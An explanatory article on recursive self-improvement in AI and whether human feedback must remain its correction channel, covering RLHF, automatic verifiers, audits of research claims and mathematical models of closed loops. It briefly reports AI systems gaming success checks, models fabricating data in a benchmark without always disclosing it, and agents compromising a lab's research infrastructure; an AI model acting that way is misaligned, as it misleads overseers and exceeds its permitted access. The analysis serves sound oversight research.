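# Human feedback as a correction channel for self-improving AI systems

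## How AI systems improve themselves and where people judge the results

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. Parts of this process are now routine engineering. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write and grade examples for training newer models, edit the software that surrounds them and run experiments in AI research. Each of these uses requires a way to decide whether a change improved the system. Developers have long relied on human feedback for this. People compare answers, review code or read results, and their judgments shape the next version. Human feedback then serves as a correction channel, the whole path by which someone notices an error, judges it, reports it and gets the system changed. Researchers disagree about whether people must always be part of this channel, or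 only until something better can replace them.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal. The proof takes the place of outside approval. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, places both ideas decades ahead of any system that could plausibly attempt them. Engineers now run parts of this self-improvement loop.

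### One turn of the loop

In each round of a self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to itself or to a successor, an evaluator scores the change, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The accepted changes shape the next round.

Developers who want a better programming assistant might have their current model, A, write training data for its successor, B. A writes 100,000 programming exercises, each with a solution. Most of the solutions are right, some are wrong, and a few are wrong in ways that look right. The evaluator scores each exercise, and the gate applies a rule, such as a minimum score, which 40,000 exercises pass. The developers then train B on those exercises by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. B also learns from any errors that got through. Finally, the developers test A and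 B on problems kept out of the training data. If B scores higher, it replaces A and writes the next 100,000 exercises.

Each exercise is judged individually, and the successor system is judged as a whole. The second check can catch what the first missed only if the two checks differ. If both use the same tests, the successor's mistakes will pass for the same reason that the faulty exercises did.

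Real methods follow this pattern closely. In STaR, one of the earlier ones, a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter keeps the useful ones, and the model trains on what is left. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one turn of any such process as an equation:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here k counts the rounds, X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the example, X is the model, Φ is the set of scores, and I is the procedure of writing, filtering and retraining. The small k on the I means that the procedure can also change between rounds, as it does in recursive self-improvement but not in ordinary self-training. A series of ever better models is therefore weak evidence of recursion, because a fixed procedure can also produce one, as Liu and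 colleagues point out.

### What can serve as an evaluator

The most direct way to evaluate an exercise is to have a person read and judge it, but this takes a lot of time. At five minutes per exercise, a single round of 100,000 exercises would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of work.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements of some outputs to score many more. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the standard formula, if the first answer scores d points more than the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until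 these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT combined these steps with an earlier stage of training on example answers. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs. Under RLHF, people in the running example might compare 20,000 pairs of exercises once, and the reward model would score everything after that. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

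Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) also removes people from the comparisons. They instead write principles, for example that a beginner should be able to follow a solution. An AI model uses the principles to choose between two candidates, and its choices train the reward model as human choices did before. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 called constitutional AI, in which AI rated harmlessness while people still rated helpfulness. People influence the AI's ratings through the wording of the principles and whatever the rating model learned from people earlier, but they don't look at the individual pairs it rates.

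Automatic checks involve no opinion about the answer. A test suite runs the solution on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators that come with a guarantee of soundness, and call learned or prompted evaluators "judges". Most test suites fall short of a full guarantee, because a sorting program can pass on ten lists and fail on the eleventh. Test suites are still fast and inexpensive enough to run a self-improvement loop with very little human input. In a system named Absolute Zero, a model invents its own reasoning tasks, and a program that executes code checks both the tasks and the answers.

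The last candidate is the model's own confidence. Developers can use the probability the model assigned to its solution, have it solve the same exercise twenty times and treat agreement as a sign of correctness, or ask it to criticise its work. These methods take little effort and need no outside check, but the evidence for them is poor. Chen and colleagues describe an influential study by Huang and co-workers, which found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback and sometimes make their answers worse by trying. Later work softened this finding a little by showing that models are better at rechecking explicit constraints than at reconsidering a long argument. Accordingly, almost every new system in the survey bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as running the code or consulting a solver. The survey ranks formal verifiers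 highest among evaluators and self-assessment lowest.

### Loops that change their own evaluator

In the example so far, B has to pass the same test as A. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's own use of AI in research, describes a clear case. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they do not describe real training runs. The comparison between models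 is still valid because the task, the checks and the timing method stayed the same.

Suppose A writes the tests as well as the exercises, and B revises them. If the pass rate then rises from 60% to 90%, the solutions may have improved or the tests may have become easier, and people can't tell which from the pass rate alone. Chen and colleagues use the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for loops that change both the system and the criteria for improvement, with no fixed outside anchor.

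An outside standard for good answers matters more here than whether the evaluator changes. Developers who collect new human ratings every few months and retrain the reward model also get a different evaluator each time, but the new evidence comes from people, not from the system being evaluated. A method called V-STaR also retrains its evaluator, using both the model's correct and incorrect solutions. Neither approach is open-ended in the survey's sense as long as something outside the loop determines which answers are good.

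### Who looks at the result

Loops also differ in what people do while the loop is running. Researchers call it "human in the loop" when a person reviews each change. For example, a programmer reads every exercise before it enters the training data. With a human "on the loop", an automatic evaluator assigns the scores and people audit the outcome. The programmer reads a sample of 200 exercises, looks at B's results and decides whether B should replace A. In a closed loop, the system generates, evaluates and applies its own changes, and B replaces A as soon as its score is high enough.

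Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed falls in the middle, with a person on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and they consider the most consequential to be those in which the system also rewrites its own evaluator. They caution that their count may miss work at the leading laboratories, where the most advanced loops would be, because they can see only what those laboratories publish.

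The type of evaluator does not determine how much people are involved. A reward model trained on thousands of human ratings can run in a closed loop that nobody monitors, while a person may approve every change based only on automatic test results. If a training method has "human feedback" in its name, its scores originally came from people, but there may be nobody who would notice if those scores stopped making sense.

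In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents, which are copies of the model that act on their own over many steps, worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the nearly perfect score did not show that the agents had solved the broader problem.

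### How far practice had come by late 2026

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a loose measure of progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August the company judged its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

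The share of work that AI systems do with little supervision measures human involvement more directly. Anthropic reported that, as of August, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figures appear in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

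Over the summer, people at OpenAI intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. In October, agents working unaided finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relayed the 46% figure.

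Some of the evidence on AI progress comes from AI evaluators. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, but another copy of Claude decided what counted as success. OpenAI's September success rates also came from an AI classifier. That makes outside tests valuable, and one of them was less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

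People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026. OpenAI says people also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It used that power in July, when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. At Anthropic, people also review code, and their reviewing has become a bottleneck.

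It is harder to say how long people will keep making the remaining decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. This comparison favors the models because the researchers had chosen badly in every case. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

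*When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who expect such trends to lead to fully automated research and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who belongs to the first group, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that people need tools to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and fits human intentions. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into two tasks: checking whether a result is good and choosing what is worth evaluating in the first place. Stronger evaluators could gradually take over the checking, but the paper's ranking of evaluators does not help with the choosing.

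## What it would mean for human correction to be required

Whether better evaluators could replace people depends on what people contribute to a self-improvement loop. They may set the standard for a good result, know things that no instrument records, stand in for tests that nobody has built yet, or have a right to decide. Developers could replace some of these contributions but not others.

### When a higher score is not an improvement

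A self-improvement loop is valid if the changes it accepts are improvements by the standard that matters, not only by the score it uses. Suppose the programming assistant A solves 75% of a set of test problems and its successor B solves 80%. The five extra points may be luck, or the developers may have tried many versions of B on the same problems and kept the one that happened to do best. In either case, B may be no better than A on new problems. Or B may be better at such problems, but they don't test for something else the developers want, such as code that a colleague can read and maintain.

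Validity depends on both whether the successor really scores better and whether the score measures what people want. More test problems and careful statistics help to answer only the first question.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics loop with careful tests but a faulty measure of success. The loop accepted a new skill only after the skill passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Yet in 123 rounds the robot never completed the task its developers wanted. The automatic check for reaching a target used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. People had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

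### How well studies support their claims

The robot is one case in an audit of research on recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 173 preprints from before 18 October 2026 whose title or abstract contained that phrase or a close variant. Of these, 114 described a loop that researchers had run and evaluated, and in 90 the researchers called their own system recursive self-improvement.

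The audit separates claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. For each kind of claim, the auditors specified the evidence needed and recorded whether each study reported it. They counted the tests that researchers ran, regardless of the results.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
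| Gains build up over rounds | Outside tests at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that make the claim |
| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full reruns, each with an outside test | 20 of 90 |
| The improver itself got better | Old and new improvers applied to identical systems on equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim |
| The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated comparisons of old and new improvers | Not counted |

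Under a looser criterion, 81 of the 90 studies tested the final system on something beyond the development tasks. But 14 of them also used the test tasks to choose between versions, five used held-out tasks for only part of the main result, and eight did not report how the tests related to the self-improvement loop.

Choosing between versions matters because it can raise the measured score even when no version is better. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the loop will on average accept about four changes and raise its score by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the error. With a standard deviation of two points, the developers would see a gain of about five points, but a test on fresh tasks would show no gain on average.

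Showing that an improver got better is harder than showing that a product did, because the improver and the system it improves change together. The same improver might add one point to a nearly perfect system and eight to one with obvious faults, so larger gains in later rounds don't show that the improver got better. The most direct solution is to apply the old and new improvers to identical copies of one system. In the MetaRSI project, the updated improver added 7.2 points to its copy and the original added 4.9. In the AIDE² project, an agent that the system discovered and one that people engineered finished within 0.002 of each other, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

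Fresh tasks don't help much if the final grader shares the bias of the evaluator that guided the loop. Suppose that evaluator overrates long answers, and over several rounds the answers grow long enough to earn six undeserved points. A final grader with the same bias will overstate the improvement by six points, and one with half the bias will overstate it by three. In a self-play study that the auditors discuss, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the correct answer stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

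Exposing such a bias requires a grader whose errors have a different cause, such as a program that runs the answer or a panel of experts. Of the 25 studies whose outputs were at least partly open-ended, one relied on human raters alone, four on an AI judge alone and 15 on a mixture of graders. The other five reported no test beyond development.

The audit's method allowed a small comparison of human and AI judgement. An AI assistant proposed answers to a long list of questions about each study. A person then answered the same questions for 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the AI's answers, and the two disagreed 177 times. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from the AI, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. The AI had often given studies too much credit for independent testing. Only 45% of the sampled studies of self-described recursive systems used test tasks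 that had played no part in selection, so the 60% in the full count is probably too high. In 55% of these studies, researchers presented a broader scope than they had tested, although this figure includes statements about the motivation for the work.

### From noticing an error to fixing it

When a score misses something people want, a person may still be able to correct the system. But the correction channel fails if any of its four parts fails: seeing the behaviour, judging it, reporting it and changing the system.

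Suppose 40 of the 40,000 exercises that A wrote for B's training contain solutions that hide errors from the user. A programmer who reads a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. An AI system can also leave its faults out of its reports. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of self-improvement research describes a benchmark that gave seven leading models research tasks with missing data. All seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. A person who read only the final report of a model that did not disclose this would have had little reason to object.

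The programmer may also see a faulty solution and approve it, perhaps because the code looks tidy. Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject something good. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, warn that if people reward an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent can't discover better strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

Even a programmer who recognises the fault may be unable to report it if they can only pick the better of two answers and both hide errors. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses people's votes both to evaluate models and to guide their further development, and collected roughly 1,300 accepted votes at each stage. The researchers treat votes as partial measurements of what people value, and say that separate evaluations of capability and safety should complement them.

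Finally, a clear report may have no effect because it arrives after the developers have trained B, or because they add only one corrected exercise to 40,000 others, which is too little to alter B's habits. If each part of the channel works nine times out of ten once the earlier parts have worked, the whole channel corrects about 66% of errors. More reviewers would raise the chance of seeing a fault, but they couldn't make up for developers who ignore their reports.

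People correct a model when they rate its current answers and the ratings affect its training. Human training data alone isn't a correction channel. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, started from about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had created over many years, then generated 100 million more. Those mathematicians influenced the system but didn't judge anything it did.

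An engineer who monitors an AI system can see and sometimes judge its actions, but can't correct it without a way to influence the next version. An off switch lets people stop the system, but not learn what to change. Developers who stop a faulty training run still have to find the fault before they can safely start another.

### Four senses of "required"

Human correction might be required by definition, if "better" means better by human standards. Chen, Wang and Qu come close to this view. They define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, and describe every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgement. Under this definition the requirement is permanent, but it is met once people have chosen the standard. They don't have to check each result against it, just as a grocer can weigh apples in kilograms, which are also a human convention, without anyone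 from the standards office present.

Humans would have to return if the standard became outdated. Chen, Wang and Qu use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that is honest, stable and open to outside evidence but pursues a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Detecting this requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own, because every score inside the loop can look good.

People may instead be required because they have information that no other source can supply. In an example from Silver and Sutton, only the person who ate a cake can say whether it tasted good. This need can end for one kind of information at a time, as instruments or predictions from past reports become accurate enough. It is harder to see how it could end for preferences that people have not formed yet. A parent who has never used an AI tutor may not know how much it should help a child, in which case there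 is no settled opinion for a machine to predict.

A more modest claim is that people are required in practice because no automatic evaluator is good enough yet. Human correction would then be a temporary safeguard, needed until an evaluator matched people at the judgement in question and kept doing so on the outputs of systems trained to satisfy it. Evaluators had not reached that point for judging research proposals by July 2026. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey, contains 1,099 proposals based on conference submissions, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals, though a newer model could do better.

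Finally, human involvement may be required because people have a right to decide. A doctor may know better than a patient which operation would help and still need the patient's consent. If people have a similar right over how AI systems change, human involvement would be a structural requirement, one that holds however capable the system becomes and however accurate other evaluators are. It would end only if people gave up the right or the moral case for it turned out to be wrong.

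### Who expects people to stay

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for keeping people permanently involved. They oppose the goal of AI that improves itself without people and instead propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, much as they already do for coding. People and AI would jointly choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, and both would become more capable as a result.

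They expect this to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer because people could steer the research at every step. They warn that an autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that ignores human needs, and they want people to be "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of all kinds of decisions.

The argument about speed can't justify always involving people. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they rely partly on AI not yet being mature enough to improve itself fully. Their position paper also includes no experiment that compares co-improvement with autonomous research. The argument about steering could hold for longer, but only while people understand the research well enough to steer it. After that, keeping people involved would have to be justified by a right to decide, and Weston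 and Foerster don't develop a case for one. Some evidence does favour designing the collaboration carefully. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a study of economics research in which reliability depended less on the model's capability than on how people and the machine divided the work.

Chen, Wang and Qu think people are required in practice. They call people the field's "verification layer of last resort", expect to need them for some time, and want researchers to take care in building whatever eventually replaces them. Liu and colleagues likewise say that sustained autonomy requires less dependence on human judgements, and they describe feedback progressing from human ratings to tests, AI judges and finally evaluators that adapt. No benchmark yet measures whether a system can recognise that a goal is out of date, according to Chen, Wang and Qu, who propose giving systems deliberately outdated objectives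 and scoring them on whether they notice.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that correction need not come from humans, as long as something outside the system can prove the system wrong. Much of their mathematics concerns how much outside influence a loop needs. An automated laboratory that reads instruments and tests its own hypotheses may need very little human help and still be open to correction. But a large collection of human writing may correct almost nothing if it repeats what the model already represents.

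This works well for mistakes about the world, but it is less clear how it applies to mistakes about what people want. A clinical trial can disprove a prediction about a drug's side effects, but it can't determine whether patients would accept those effects in exchange for a longer life. Evidence that a system is wrong about that has to come from patients, directly or indirectly. So on questions of preference, the outside correction that Zenil and colleagues demand requires information from people.

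Silver and Sutton expect people to provide a shrinking share of the input. They believe learning from human judgements limits AI to what people already understand, and that agents will get past this limit by learning from the results of their own actions. Both have since co-founded companies to pursue this approach. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver's company is worth $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

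Silver and Sutton's proposal keeps a place for human feedback, although Weston and Foerster present it as leaving little room for cooperation with people. The system learns at two levels. A fitness assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, while the user's reports of satisfaction change how the reward combines those measurements. The user provides little feedback, but their satisfaction remains the overall goal.

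Silver and Sutton suggest that human feedback could stop an AI that maximises paperclip production before it uses up the Earth's resources. That would require every step of the correction channel to work in time, including the step in which people's concern changes the reward. They acknowledge that agents which act independently for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that their method can't guarantee perfect alignment.

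### Five test cases

Human correction is required in the definitional sense in all the cases below, simply because people chose the standard in each. Whether it is required in the other senses depends on the case.

| Case | What only people know | What lacks a good automatic evaluator | What a right to decide would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Nothing about who won | Nothing | How people use the program |
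| Proof writer with a checker | What the theorem should express | Which theorems are worth proving | Which problems to work on |
| Chat assistant | Whether an answer helped this user | The quality of open-ended answers | The user's own choices |
| AI research agent | What people want from the next system | The choice of research direction | Whether to build and release a successor |
| Perfect emulation of the reviewer | Nothing, while the match holds | Nothing the reviewer could judge | Whatever the reviewer was entitled to decide |

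In Go, the rules determine the winner, so a program can learn by playing against itself, without anyone judging its moves. Human correction could even make the program play worse. AlphaZero, which learned through self-play, discovered strategies that changed how people play, and an expert who vetoed unfamiliar moves might have kept it from finding them.

A proof checker catches invalid steps, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally adds an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it, but a person who understands the original question may notice the mistake.

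A chat assistant depends on people much more directly. A reward model may predict what most users prefer and still be wrong about one user who wanted a shorter explanation. *RSI Arena* leaves open how much feedback reliable improvement needs, and what kind. Better predictions could reduce the amount of feedback needed, but they wouldn't settle who should decide. For example, correctly predicting that a user will regret a purchase doesn't give an assistant the right to cancel it.

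The research agent is the most contested case, because automatic tests cover only part of its work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that a loop needs something to generate a signal and something to change it. He describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering for the experiments, but they did not change course when an approach had clearly failed.

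The system A-Evolve-Training did better with a narrower goal. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, it ran all the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human involvement, and came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Software can therefore sometimes detect a bad proxy without a person's help. But the system had an external score for comparison, and people had chosen its objective. The experiment did not test whether it could detect that the objective itself was wrong.

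If a computer emulation of a human reviewer gave the same verdict as the reviewer in every case, for the same reasons, developers could run a thousand copies, and a shortage of reviewers would no longer be a reason to skip checks. The emulation would also repeat the reviewer's mistakes, and its approval would not guarantee validity any more than the reviewer's would. If the reviewer later learned something and changed their mind, the emulation would need the same experience to keep matching the reviewer's verdicts. Otherwise, the reviewer would again have information that it lacked.

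As long as the match holds, however, nobody can defend human review on the grounds that the reviewer has better information or judgement. Anyone who still insists on asking the reviewer has to argue that the decision belongs to the reviewer, even when everyone already knows the answer.

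## Why a closed loop cannot tell improvement from change

Asking who should judge a system's changes assumes that the system can't judge them itself. Zenil and colleagues defend this assumption, arguing that a model that learns only from its own output can't find out whether it is getting better. Their argument applies only to loops in which the training data, the evaluator and the evidence all come from the model itself. A loop that runs without human review may still receive an external signal, for example from a program that runs the model's code, and in that case the argument doesn't cover it.

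### Imitation has no direction

Suppose the programming assistant A writes exercises with solutions, and its successor B learns to imitate all of them, with no gate in between. Let Q stand for A's probabilities of producing each possible output, and R for B's. Training penalises B for giving a low probability to something A wrote. The average penalty is

expected loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable A's output is, and no change to B affects it. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for differing from A. It is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q, so the best successor under this objective is an exact copy of A.

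In a simple example, the only two outputs are "right" and "wrong", and 90% of A's solutions are right. A copy of A then has an expected loss of 0.469 bits on A's solutions, while a successor that is right 95% of the time has an expected loss of 0.499 bits. The successor has a higher loss even though it is the better programmer, and more training would push it back towards A's error rate.

A gate can help because it changes what B imitates. If 90 of every 100 solutions from A are right, and a test suite removes half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, 90 right and 5 wrong solutions remain. If B imitates that filtered set exactly, it is right 94.7% of the time. The loss formula is unchanged, so the improvement comes from the tests. If A instead discarded solutions at random, B would still be right 90% of the time.

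Models have made large gains from text they wrote themselves. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a method called Self-Instruct, in which a model expanded 175 seed tasks into about 52,000 instructions. Training on them raised the model's score on an instruction-following test by 33 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the formula, because the model learned from answers to a chosen set of prompts rather than from a sample of its ordinary output, and the choice of prompts brought in information about what the developers wanted. The paper concludes that such loops are reliable only when coupled to signals from outside the model.

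Real learners also don't copy perfectly. They pick up some patterns more easily than others, and over many generations this bias can push the loop toward those patterns. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which generations of learners, each trained on generated data, settle on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading. That helps if the world has the same structure. But a learner that prefers regular patterns may also drop an exception that matters, such as the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, and the increase in regularity would look the same whether it was helpful or harmful.

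### What a system can learn by thinking

Suppose the maintainers of a software library change how one function rounds numbers after A's training has ended. A could write a million exercises about rounding, but they would contain no more evidence about the change than A had at the start. The general result behind this is the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

Here M is the unknown fact, D is everything the system has to work with, and Y is its output. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds if the system makes Y only from D and random choices that don't depend on M. If two rounding rules are equally likely and D contains no hint of which one applies, A and everything it writes contain zero bits of information about the answer. Running the new library once could supply the missing bit, but the result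 is new evidence, so it has to be added to D.

A closed loop can still learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inequality ignores how much computation it takes to work something out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a program that plays itself for thousands of hours gains no information, yet it ends up far better at chess. A learner with limited computing power can have the rules without having worked out what follows from them.

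Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the output of three very simple programs that repeatedly update each cell in a row based on its neighbours. One program's output was so regular that the model quickly learned all there was to learn. Another's looked like noise, and the model made no progress. On the third, the model kept improving as it used more computation. The programs were almost equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so the output of a simple program can contain a lot to learn or almost nothing.

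Zenil and colleagues accept this point. Suppose a list of eight digits contains a single 1, and a learner wants to find its position. The whole list contains three bits of information about the position, but a learner who has read only the first four digits has gained two bits on average. Reading the other four raises that average to three without adding any information to the list.

The researchers also tested the idea on 48 hidden programs, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. They gave several prediction methods the first 16 digits of each sequence and had them predict the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 digits got 54.4% right, little better than guessing. Another method searched a catalogue for every program that fitted the same digits and averaged their predictions, which got 74.8% right. This shows that search can make better use of fixed evidence,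 but the researchers had supplied the catalogue, and it contained the correct programs. Some of the improvement therefore reflects what people already knew about the problem.

The data-processing inequality still prevents a closed loop from learning a fact that its starting information doesn't determine. The loop can get better at chess or arithmetic, where the answers follow from the rules, but it can't discover the new rounding rule or whether users like its explanations. Finding more structure isn't necessarily an improvement either. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

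### How much correction is enough

If a loop needs outside correction, people might expect to have to supply a fixed share of the training data in every round. Zenil and colleagues show that this is not so. Let P be the distribution of outputs that the developers want. In round t, a share aₜ of the successor's training data comes from P and the rest comes from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ

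Subtracting P from both sides gives

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − aₜ)(Qₜ − P)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − aₜ. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the original error is (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₜ₋₁).

The correction fades away in both of these schedules. With aₜ = 1/(t+2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the remaining error after t rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1), which shrinks towards zero. With aₜ = 1/(t+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the remaining error is (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which never falls below one half.

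| Rounds | Error left, constant share of 5% | Error left, share 1/(t+2) | Error left, share 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 63% | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | Almost none | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The two fading schedules supply different total amounts of correction. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65. As long as no single round replaces all the data, the error disappears if and only if the total grows without limit.

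A shrinking share of outside examples doesn't necessarily mean less work for whoever supplies them. The calculation so far assumes that each model learns its training distribution perfectly, but real models learn from a limited number of examples, and chance variation in those examples adds new error. Zenil and colleagues prove that the error still vanishes if the total correction is unlimited and the number of outside examples per round keeps growing. In their example, the outside share is 1/(t+2) and the number of training examples is (t+2)². As the training set grows from 100 examples to 10,000, the outside share falls from 10% to 1%, but the number of outside examples rises from 10 to 100.

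### When the standard moves

All of this assumes that P stays the same. The following derivation drops that assumption. It extends Zenil and colleagues' model and does not come from their paper or any other source.

Suppose that P shifts by a distance d after every round, always in the same direction, and that the correction share stays at a. Let eₜ be the gap between the standard and the model. Correction shrinks the gap to (1 − a)eₜ, and the shift then adds d:

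eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₜ + d

The gap stops changing when the amount removed, a × e, equals the amount added, d. The lasting error is therefore d/a.

For example, suppose the share of users who prefer short explanations rises by 0.2 percentage points per round, so d = 0.002, and 5% of each training set reflects current preferences, so a = 0.05. The gap settles at 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, which leaves the model 4 percentage points, or 20 rounds of change, behind its users. Cutting the correction share to 1% would leave it 20 percentage points behind.

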